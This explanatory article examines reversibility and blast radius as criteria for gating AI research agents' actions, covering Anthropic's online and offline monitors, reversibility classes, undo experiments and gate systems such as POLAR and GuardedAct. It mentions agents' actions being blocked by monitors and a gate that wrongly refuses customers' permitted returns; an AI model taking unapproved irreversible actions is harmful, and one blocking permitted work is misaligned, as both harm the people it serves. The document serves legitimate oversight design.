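# Reversibility and blast radius as criteria for deciding which actions of AI research agents need approval

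## Research agents, approval tiers and the one-way-door rule

Reversibility and blast radius are two criteria for deciding which actions an AI research agent may take on its own and which need approval first. A research agent is an AI system that does research by using tools to write code, launch computing jobs, change data and send results to people or other systems. Reversibility is how fully and easily an action's effects can be undone, and by whom. Blast radius is the set of people, systems and results that an action can affect if it is wrong, weighted by their importance and the likelihood of the effect. Sorting actions this way resembles an older management rule, Jeff Bezos's distinction between one-way and two-way doors. It matters in AI laboratories because agents there now do a large part of the daily work, far more than people can check step by step.

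### Research agents and the scale of their work

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a language model learns better from data without duplicates. The agent writes a program that detects duplicate documents, saves a filtered copy of the data, starts two training runs on the laboratory's computers, compares the resulting models and writes a summary. It may issue several hundred commands along the way. Here, an action is any command that reads or changes something outside the agent. Most of these actions involve only files that nobody else uses, but a few involve data, machines or programs that colleagues depend on. The agent uses the same tools for both, and the commands often look similar.

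In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated its own research and development on Epoch AI's scale of "Automation Levels" in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the system would identify a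 problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it alone.

The figures on volume matter more for the question of approval. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An online monitor checked every action before it ran, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second, offline monitor examines what agents have already done. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people.

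All of these numbers are Anthropic's own. The 26 per cent figure is the most subjective, since it depends on someone's judgement that a piece of work counts as "led", and Mint notes that the company measured it from internal records such as Slack messages. Counts of agents and of blocked actions leave less room for interpretation, though they describe one platform at one company. Anthropic has said that it will bring in outside evaluators to check such metrics. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since carried out one outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers outside the company must therefore still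 take much of the detail on trust. The argument that follows would hold even if the true figures were ten times smaller.

### Tiers and gates

A gate holds an action until a person or a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) allows it. A tier is a group of actions that are treated the same way. A simple scheme has three tiers. Actions in the lowest tier run freely. Actions in the middle tier also run at once, but the agent notifies someone, who can then step in. Actions in the highest tier wait at a gate for approval. Anthropic's online monitor is an automated gate that every action must pass before it runs. The offline monitor examines actions only after they have happened, so it is not a gate.

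It would be impractical for a laboratory to replace tiers with human approval of every action. At only ten seconds each, reviewing a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 17,000 full-time staff, and ten seconds is far too little time to judge a change to a training program. The delays would also do as much damage as the wage bill. If the billion decisions all came from the 30,000 agents on the main platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, day and night, so an agent that waited five minutes for each answer would spend most of its time idle.

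Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review, one kind of approval, has become the constraint. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If review used to fill a quarter of a project's time, *p* is 0.75, and even infinitely fast agents can make the project at most four times faster, because review still takes as long as before. The speedup is smaller still if there is more code to review. People who must approve hundreds of requests a day also tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval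 fatigue.

The opposite policy, requiring no approval and relying on review afterwards, avoids delays. Anthropic's finding that individual agents rarely misbehave, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), gives this policy some support. But at a billion decisions a month, blocking one in 47,000 means about 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day. Some of these may have been harmless, since a monitor can also block safe actions. Even if only one in a hundred was dangerous, a laboratory without gates would have let about seven dangerous actions a day go ahead. Anthropic also expects the stakes to rise, because agents may make more consequential decisions as they take over more of the work.

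The case for letting an action run first and reviewing it later also depends on whether its effects can be reversed. Later review works well when the reviewer can still fix the problem, but it does little good once a file is permanently lost or a secret has leaked.

Approval tiers are a middle course between the two policies, but they only help if actions are sorted well. The stakes of agents' actions vary enormously. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, describes uses ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage, and it found that Claude Code, its programming agent, was working for longer stretches without human involvement. A single level of scrutiny would be too strict for most of these actions and too lax for the rest. Human attention is also scarce. If people at Anthropic see about 50 escalated cases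 a week while agents make hundreds of millions of decisions, a laboratory needs a principle for choosing which cases reach a person, and it needs to apply that principle before an action runs if later review would be too late.

### Bezos's one-way and two-way doors

The best-known principle of this kind comes from business. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then-chief executive, set it out in his 2015 letter to shareholders, published in April 2016. In *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), the Los Angeles Times reported that Bezos, writing about how a large company can keep inventing, complained that big organisations fall into "one-size-fits-all" decision-making.

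In a letter reprinted by NOBL Academy, Bezos distinguished two types of decision. Type 1 decisions are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". He called them one-way doors, because someone who walks through and dislikes what is on the other side cannot get back, and he wanted organisations to make them slowly and methodically, after wide consultation. Most decisions, he wrote, are Type 2 decisions, or two-way doors, which can be changed and which individuals with good judgement or small groups should make quickly. His successor, Andy Jassy, wrote in a later letter on Amazon's site that people can make two-way-door decisions "quickly and locally".

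Bezos worried about organisations using the heavy Type 1 process for Type 2 decisions, which he thought became more common as they grew. Business Insider quotes his list of the results, which include "slowness, unthoughtful risk aversion" and too little experimenting. In a letter a year later, also on Amazon's site, he asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" A laboratory that sent every edit of an agent's scratch files to a committee would be making the mistake Bezos described.

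Bezos wrote much less about the opposite error, using the light process for Type 1 decisions. Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?* reproduces his remark that companies which habitually do this die out before they get large. He called this case less interesting and admitted to survivorship bias, since anyone who looks only at large companies will see many that are too cautious and few that were too reckless, because the reckless ones are gone. That is a reason to be careful about applying his emphasis to research agents. He based his warning about excessive process on what he saw in big firms, not on measurement, and he was advising managers who made a modest number of decisions and knew when they were making one. An agent makes about a thousand decisions a day and may delete something important during a routine clean-up without anything marking the deletion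 as a decision.

Bezos's rule also has no clear place for decisions that are irreversible but trivial. He describes one-way doors (Type 1) as decisions that are consequential and also irreversible or nearly irreversible, and two-way doors (Type 2) as decisions that are reversible. A company that throws away the only notes of a routine meeting cannot get them back, so the decision is not Type 2, but it is also too minor to be Type 1.

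Bezos's wording does classify decisions that are consequential but reversible, though not convincingly. If a shop mistakenly lists a television online at a tenth of its price, it can correct the listing in a minute, so the decision counts as a two-way door and a light process is enough. But a thousand customers may have placed orders before the correction. His question about being wrong is easy to answer only when little happens between the mistake and its correction.

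Jassy defines the two classes differently, but his definitions still leave some decisions in neither. His two-way door is a decision that can be taken back with "few (if any) ramifications", so the shop's mispriced television no longer qualifies. It is not a one-way door either, because he reserves that term for decisions that are quite difficult or impossible to walk back. That definition doesn't mention consequences, so the lost meeting notes would call for a methodical process. Two chief executives of the same company, using the same image, would therefore sort some ordinary decisions differently.

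The rule still gives a definite answer when a decision is grave and final or small and easily changed. A manager can settle the cases in between by common sense, but an approval scheme for agents has to settle them in advance, using criteria that a person or a classifier can apply thousands of times a day with consistent results. That requires treating reversibility and reach as separate questions, each a matter of degree. Bezos allowed for degrees of reversibility when he wrote "nearly irreversible", but he gave no way to measure them.

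### Ten actions

Ten routine AI research actions serve as test cases from here on. They can't be scored until both criteria are defined exactly, but a few terms need explaining now.

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as texts, images or questions with answers, stored in a form that a program can read. Researchers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on the examples in a training set. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights, and usually of the rest of the training state, saved at one moment during training. Researchers use it to resume an interrupted run or to study the model as it was at that point. A held-out test set is a dataset that researchers keep out of training, so that the model's score on it indicates how well the model handles new material. A shared cluster is a group of connected computers on which several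 people or teams run jobs, with a scheduling program that assigns jobs to machines.

1. **Edit a file in the agent's own branch.** The agent changes code in a branch, a separate line of versions that stays apart from the main code until someone merges the two.
2. **Launch a small training job.** The agent trains a small model for a short time, on a few processors, to try out an idea.
3. **Cancel a job on a shared cluster.** The agent stops a program that is running or waiting to run, which may be its own or a colleague's.
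4. **Delete an intermediate dataset.** The agent removes data that an earlier processing step produced on the way from raw material to a finished training set, perhaps to free storage space.
5. **Overwrite a checkpoint.** The agent saves a new checkpoint under the name of an existing one, so that the new file takes the old one's place.
6. **Change a shared evaluation script.** The agent edits a program that several teams use to score their models.
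7. **Add examples to a shared training set.** The agent puts examples that it has collected or generated into data from which other teams also train models.
8. **Score a model on a held-out test set.** The agent runs a model on the test examples and sees the result, which may influence what it tries next.
9. **Post a code snippet on a public site.** The agent publishes a few lines of code where anyone can read them, for instance in a programmers' forum when it wants help with an error.
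10. **Submit a preprint.** The agent sends a research paper to a public server that distributes papers before peer review.

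## What it means for an action to be reversible

People would say that an agent undid its mistake whether it restored the earlier state or only compensated for the effect. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action, as when an agent edits a file by mistake and then puts the old text back. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it, with a bounded loss of time or money. For example, an agent that cancels a training job by mistake can start it again from the beginning, but the job will finish later and the laboratory will pay for some of the computing twice.

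Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, trace the distinction to the saga pattern from 1980s database work, in which a program splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. One of their examples of compensation is a correction sent after a mistaken email. The correction helps, but the first email stays in the recipient's inbox.

### Five classes of action

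*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from R0 to R4. The criteria and default policies in this table come from the paper, and the research examples illustrate them.

| Class | Criterion | Default policy | Research example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking | Reading the log of a finished training run |
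| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change | Act, then notify | Editing a file in the agent's own branch |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget that someone approved in advance | Cancelling the agent's own one-hour training job, which it can run again |
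| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Cancelling a colleague's job, which only the colleague can set up again |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously | Posting a code snippet on a public site |

Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by assuming that it succeeds as requested and giving it the highest class among its effects. A script that edits a private file and then emails the result to a journal is therefore R4, even if the edit is easy to undo. Unrecognised actions are also R4. A person can still authorise an R4 action, and by default the software that Waghmare and Sufi released requests approval for every action in the top three classes.

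An action's class does not measure how much the action matters. Deleting the only copy of some worthless scratch notes is R4, because nobody can get the notes back. Bezos's two types had no clear place for a loss that is final but trivial. Here such a loss has a definite class, but a separate criterion is needed to show that it is trivial. Compensable actions can also do serious harm. Cancelling a job that takes an hour to rerun may make a team miss a conference deadline.

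Zhai and colleagues classify actions as idempotent (by which they mean read-only), reversible, compensable or irreversible. The last three roughly match R1, R2 and R4, so their scheme has nothing like R3. If an agent deletes a file that only a storage administrator can restore from a backup, they would have to call the deletion reversible, because an exact inverse exists, or irreversible, if involving the administrator is too burdensome. An approval rule needs to distinguish this case from both, because the laboratory can repair the damage but the agent cannot.

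R3 is also the least tidy class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that it combines actions that need a person for recovery with all actions on certain subjects, such as access rights and credentials, however easy they are to undo. Changing a permission is therefore R3 even if the agent could change it back in a second. R2 has a different weakness because it allows some difference to remain after the repair if the "principal" accepts it. Waghmare and Sufi define the principal as the actor whose permissions and means of recovery the class describes. When that actor is an agent and a colleague bears the consequences, the colleague should decide whether the remaining difference is acceptable.

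### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a prior state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

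An agent tidies a settings file in its own working directory and saves the new version over the old one. The agent can still write to the file, and nobody else has looked at it. But the directory has no version history and the agent kept no copy, so there is no record from which to restore the old version.

An agent transfers ownership of a results folder to a colleague's account. The system log shows who owned the folder before, and the colleague hasn't opened it yet. But only the new owner or an administrator can transfer it back, so the agent can't reverse the transfer on its own.

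A third agent adds a thousand examples to a shared training set and discovers an hour later that they are wrong. The previous version still exists and the agent has permission to restore it, so it does. By then, another team has started training a model on the faulty version, and restoring the dataset doesn't undo what that model has already learned from the bad examples.

Whether this last case breaks the rule depends on what "outside" means. Waghmare and Sufi require in one place that no "outside party" has seen the change, and in another that nobody outside the actor's control has observed it. A team in the same laboratory might not be an outside party, but it is certainly outside the agent's control. The second reading is safer for shared research data, because bad examples harm a model in the same way whoever owns it.

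A laboratory can often supply a missing record by saving the state an action will change before the action runs, so that someone can restore it. This is called capture. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, capture can lower an action to R1 only if the software confirms the save first; if the save fails, the action keeps its original class. Capture does not help when the laboratory lacks the authority to undo an action, as with a payment, or when outsiders have already seen the result, as with a published secret.

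### The same action in different settings

Under these requirements, whether an action is reversible depends on its setting as well as the action itself. If an agent deletes a results file from a shared folder, for example, whether the deletion is reversible depends on at least four things.

- **The actor.** An administrator can fetch the file from last night's backup, while the agent may have no access to backups.
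- **The time elapsed.** Many storage systems keep deleted files for a limited period and then purge them.
- **The copies held.** If a colleague downloaded the file last week, the laboratory can recover it even without a backup.
- **The work done since.** If someone has saved a new file under the same name, putting the old one back may destroy the new one.

How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances as well as on the action. Safin and Balta (2026), who study agents in regulated settings such as public administration, call reversibility "a property of the action itself" in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They are right that approval makes no difference to it, since a manager's signature on a payment doesn't make the money easier to get back. But they also say that reversibility depends on how hard rollback is in practice, which varies with permissions, backups and time. One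 of their examples of an easily reversed action is creating a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission. Once the caseworker has submitted the note, the agent's contribution is much harder to undo, although the agent's action was the same.

Zhai and colleagues likewise assign each tool a class before a task begins. They then calculate a "reversibility ratio", the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If one of a task's four tools is compensable and the other three are idempotent or reversible, the ratio is 0.75. Yet their own example of an irreversible action is deleting unique data without a backup. The same delete command may or may not fit that description, depending on whether the data is unique and whether the laboratory has a backup.

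Fixed labels are still useful as defaults, since a gate that handles thousands of actions a day cannot check every backup afresh. As a compromise, Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a class based on its broadest effect, then lower the class for narrower uses that a rule explicitly describes. Of the 536 tools in their registry, 333 have the base label R0, and 115 of the other 203 have R4. The labels are drafts, so the counts reflect Waghmare and Sufi's judgements and don't measure how often agents' actions are irreversible in practice.

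### Experiments on undoing files, commits and tables

Software often has a named undo command, but that alone does not make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether several such commands restore the earlier state, and whether they damage work that someone else has done since.

Their file experiment used four versions of a text file, which differed in character set and line endings. They tested three recovery methods on each version in four scenarios, for a total of 48 observations. The simplest method saved the whole file before the agent's edit and restored that snapshot afterwards. A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and in its current state, and tries to remove the agent's changes while keeping everyone else's. For each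 combination of scenario and method, all four versions gave the same result.

| Scenario | Whole snapshot | Snapshot only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Colleague edits a separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Declines to undo; keeps the colleague's edit | Removes the agent's edit; keeps the colleague's |
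| Colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Declines to undo; keeps the colleague's edit | Declines to undo; keeps the colleague's edit |
| The software could not save a copy first | Withholds the agent's edit | Withholds the agent's edit | Withholds the agent's edit |

Restoring the snapshot always returned the file to its starting state, which also erased any edits a colleague had made after the snapshot. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, no method removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. The careful methods left the file unchanged for a person to fix.

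A second set of tests covered six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Git records versions of code. A commit is a saved version, and a "soft reset" moves a branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files on disk. In the ordinary case, the soft reset undid a commit perfectly. Waghmare and Sufi then made a commit during a merge, when Git is combining two branches and keeps small marker files that identify the incoming one. The soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers. Committing again at that point would save the combined text with no record that a second branch had been merged. The draft registry had labelled committing R1 without mentioning this exception.

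An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In Git, after another contributor had added a commit on top of the agent's, the command to go back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file remained on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this error.

The result was even more misleading with SQLite, a small database program. The tool created a table, and the researchers undid this by removing it. If someone had added a row in the meantime, that row was erased too. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have shown a perfect recovery. A sound test has to check both that the mistaken effect is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

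Capture worked well in another SQLite test. The tool for changing rows makes each change permanent before it returns, so a later rollback command cannot undo it, and the registry labels the tool R4. But when the researchers had saved the old value, they could restore it with an update that applied only if the row had not changed since. This worked even after another row had changed. If the same row had changed, the update left the newer value in place.

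Recovery can depend as much on the method used as on the saved state. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the closed tab recovered the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Opening the same address again did not recover it in any of the three browsers, and neither method recovered a draft from a richer text editor. They ran the browsers in different ways, so Safari's different result may not come from the browser itself.

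All of these tests used synthetic material, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims about their own scheme. Two or four versions of a short text are closer to one result repeated than to independent trials. The later edits always came before the undo, so the tests didn't cover edits made during it. The results therefore can't show how often recovery fails in a working laboratory. They are more persuasive as counterexamples, because one lost set of merge markers refutes the claim that a soft reset always undoes a commit. The successes prove much less, particularly as about half of the ratings in Sufi's own AI-assisted review differed from the draft labels.

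### Reachability and learned resets

Researchers faced this problem before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, they had to stop agents from damaging the environment while pursuing a goal. An early idea was to forbid any action that would leave the agent unable to return to its starting state. This rule is too strict for tasks that require an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, and it doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones.

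Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty instead of a ban. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus *β* × *d*, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and *d* measures how far the agent has disturbed its surroundings. Their measure compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

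*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x* if it acts as well as possible. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all possible states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

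A world of three datasets, each either present or deleted and with no backups, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. While all three datasets exist, the agent can reach any of the eight by choosing which datasets to delete. After it deletes one, it can reach only the four states without that dataset, so the penalty is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. Deleting two datasets leaves two reachable states and a penalty of 0.75, and deleting all three leaves one state and a penalty of 0.875. A measure based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state would give the maximum penalty of 1 in all three cases. If one dataset had a permanent backup, deleting only that dataset would carry no penalty, because all eight states would remain reachable.

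The choice of baseline was just as important. In one simulated environment, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent using relative reachability with the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly. This stopped the customer from doing something legitimate. Restoring a whole-file snapshot causes a similar problem when it erases a colleague's paragraph. Krakovna and colleagues found it better to compare against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. With that baseline, their penalty performed well in all three of their main test environments.

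Those environments were tiny grids. The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other and a simulator to show what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues say this isn't practical for anything more complex. The formula also counts all states equally, so losing a scratch file could weigh as much as losing a year's results. They suggested weighting states differently but did not test the idea.

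*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) treats reversibility as a skill that an agent can learn. The agent learns two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy practises returning the environment to its starting condition. Before each forward action runs, the system estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over, an early example of an automated gate based on reversibility. In the simplest set-up the estimate is the probability of a successful reset, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action whose estimated chance of recovery is below 40 per cent.

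In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly.

In this system, whether an action is reversible depends on the agent's skill, so an action it can't undo today may become acceptable after more practice. Eysenbach and colleagues had no direct way to recognise an irreversible state, so they declared one after a fixed number of failed resets, even though a more skilful agent might have recovered. The agent also learns which states are dangerous partly by entering them, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so with a laboratory's only copy of a dataset.

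### Searching for an inverse at run time

A newer system, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), tries to work out how to undo each action before the agent takes it, instead of relying on a declared class. It starts with a hand-written list of how tools relate to one another, such as one tool exactly reversing another or compensating for it at some loss. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR looks up the current state and searches the list for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Exact inverses score close to 1, compensating steps score lower depending on what is lost, and external side effects score 0.

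POLAR gives each sequence of steps for undoing an action the score of its weakest step. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, a sequence with steps scoring 0.99 and 0.81 scores 0.81, so it passes.

This approach can account for conditions that a fixed label would miss, such as whether a booking can still be cancelled. It still needs human judgement, because people have to write the relations and set their weights. POLAR also never runs the inverse sequence to check that it works. If someone entered a soft reset as the exact inverse of a commit, POLAR would accept it even during a merge, unless that person had thought of the exception.

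Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks with six language models in three domains. Average task reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Most of the larger gains came from weaker models handling airline bookings, while results in retail often got worse. In retail, the gate frequently blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer asked for. Low reversibility is a reason to check with someone, but refusing the action outright can defeat the purpose of the task.

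It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so the gate blocked almost every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so simply blocking changes might explain the whole gain. Task reward also doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so it remains unclear whether POLAR makes agents safer.

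### Rollback in existing agent systems

Little research on agents addresses recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memory and other state between sessions. Only 27, about 6 per cent, offered any mechanism for rolling back decisions that the stored state had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The 6 per cent figure is a rough estimate for one research area and does not cover deployed products. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so they probably did not understate how common it is in that literature.

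*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public evidence on 38 practical agent systems, most of them for programming, and found that 34 at least documented some form of rollback or undo. Fifteen of those systems had a public report of someone using the feature in real work, and only one of these reports described a full recovery. A user of the programming agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Kilo Code's undo command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

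These reports don't show how often failures occur, because most come from public bug trackers, where people write when something has gone wrong. AI models also initially coded the evidence, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The reports do confirm that real users also lose later work, a failure Waghmare and Sufi produced with artificial files.

Compensation for effects in outside systems was even rarer. Three of the 12 research prototypes that Hapuarachchi examined had tested it, but none of the 38 practical systems offered it for an agent's own actions. When an agent's mistake reaches beyond the files that its software controls, people generally have to work out how to repair the damage themselves.

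## What blast radius measures

Blast radius measures how far an agent's mistake spreads, which affects how much people have to repair. Engineers have defined and measured it in several ways, and some of their definitions omit information a laboratory needs.

### From explosives to cloud computing

A bomb's blast radius is the distance within which its explosion has effects. Safety rules require greater distances for larger quantities of explosives, so a depot can protect its neighbours by storing explosives further from them or by keeping less in one place. Engineers who run large computer systems borrowed the term for the extent of the damage when one component fails, and they limit that damage in similar ways.

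Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses "blast radius reduction" to mean reducing the number of resources and customers that each outage affects (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020, *Millions of Tiny Databases*). AWS pursues this in addition to making outages rare and short. Brooker, Chen and Ping trace their project to an outage on 21 April 2011, when a faulty network change made 13 per cent of the storage volumes in one group of data centres unavailable. The failing storage servers then sent so many repeated requests to a central control system that it slowed down, which disrupted the storage service across the whole region.

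Brooker and colleagues responded by building a database from many small, independent cells. Each cell holds the records for one storage volume, so a faulty update that crashes a cell should affect only that volume. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. If ten cells share 100 requests equally and one cell fails, 90 requests still go through. AWS applies the same idea to hardware. According to DSHR's Blog's *Blast Radius* (2021), it replaced large backup power systems, which needed a room of their own, with a small one in each rack of computers.

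Engineers also limit the damage from changes by releasing them to a few machines or users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a new version of a program that fails on 20 per cent of requests. If that version receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, the whole service fails on 1 per cent of requests (0.05 × 0.20). Engineers can then withdraw the new version before most users encounter it.

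### GuardedAct's formula

These measures limit the damage from any fault, whatever its cause. An approval gate needs an estimate for one particular action before it runs. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, give a formula for this as part of GuardedAct, a system in which a language model proposes repairs to a failing web application. Such an application consists of many small programs, or services, that depend on one another. The blast radius *B* of an action *a* on a target service *t* is

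*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum runs over every service *s* within *d* steps of *t* in the dependency graph, a map of which services depend on which. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic, scaled between 0 and 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the estimated probability that action *a* degrades *s*.

GuardedAct estimates that probability by trying the action in a simulated copy of the application. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50 per cent longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The estimate is the share of the simulated period that the service spends degraded, so a service degraded for 30 of the default 60 simulated seconds gets 0.5.

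The total has no natural unit and can exceed 1. Cai and colleagues interpret it by comparing it with 50 past incidents, and divide scores into low, medium and high risk at roughly the one-third and two-thirds points. GuardedAct combines this score with a separate reversibility score to decide whether a person must approve the action.

Other definitions would rank the same actions differently. *MemSentry* (2026), which deals with attacks on agents' memories, measures the share of a system's components that an operation can reach, without weighting them by importance or likelihood. Inho Kang (2025), a solutions architect at AWS, defines blast radius as the "maximum impact" of a failure. GuardedAct's sum is closer to an average, so an action with a 1 per cent chance of disabling a service of weight 1 adds only 0.01 to the score, the same as an action certain to disturb a service of weight 0.01.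 A laboratory that worries mainly about rare disasters would also want to see the maximum.

### The research dependency graph

In research, the graph runs from datasets to the models trained on them, then to evaluations of those models and to the conclusions drawn from the scores. It also includes code, since every score depends on the script that calculated it. An arrow from one item to another means that an error in the first can make the second wrong.

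Suppose an agent wants to change how a shared evaluation script treats blank answers. Three pieces of work depend on the script. The agent could also make the same change in a private notebook, a file of code and notes that feeds only its own draft summary. With invented weights and probabilities, the formula gives these scores:

| Target | What depends on it | Weight | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
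| Shared script | Choice of the next model to train | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Shared script | Weekly progress report | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Shared script | Old demonstration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Shared script, total** | | | | **0.46** |
| Private notebook | Agent's draft summary | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Private notebook, total** | | | | **0.05** |

The change to the script scores about nine times as high, although the agent might type exactly the same line in both places.

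The score is only as accurate as the graph. If the agent knows about the old demonstration but not the other two uses, it will calculate 0.01 for the script and conclude that the change is safer than editing its own notebook. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a complete graph, which a rapidly changing system may not have. Research graphs are probably even less complete, because a cluster's logs can show which jobs read a file but not that a colleague copied a number from it into a slide.

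The formula's other inputs don't transfer easily either. Cai and colleagues set *d* to 3 because, in a pilot study, effects more than three steps away contributed less than 2 per cent of the degradation they observed. In research, the path from a raw dataset to a filtered dataset, a model, a score and a conclusion has four steps, so this limit would leave out the conclusion. There is also less reason to expect the effect to fade with distance, since a false score remains just as false when someone copies it into a paper.

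Traffic is also a poor guide to importance. An evaluation that a laboratory runs twice a year, before deciding whether to release a model, gets little traffic but may matter more than one that runs every hour. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give each piece of work, and the agent's own team may underrate another team's work.

### Number, importance, outsiders and time

"Blast radius" can refer to several quantities. The simplest is the number of people or things affected, which itself has two parts. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents respond to risk, distinguishes "scale", the number of things an action touches directly, from "system dependency", the extent to which others rely on the thing it touches. An email to every employee has a large scale. Editing a company-wide email template touches only one file, but everyone who uses the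 template depends on it, so an agent that counts only the files it changes will miss the system dependency.

How many things an action affects is separate from how important they are. Ten abandoned experiments may matter less than one that a team is about to publish. GuardedAct's weights account for this, but *MemSentry*'s fraction does not.

Whether an effect leaves the organisation also matters. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the consequences of agents' actions, distinguishes effects that stay within the user's own objects from those that reach another party, an external address or shared state. This test is useful for an approval gate because it doesn't require a complete graph. However, it puts a shared folder in the same class as a stranger's inbox. A laboratory can tell its own teams to discard a bad score, but it can't order outsiders to do so and often doesn't know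 who they are.

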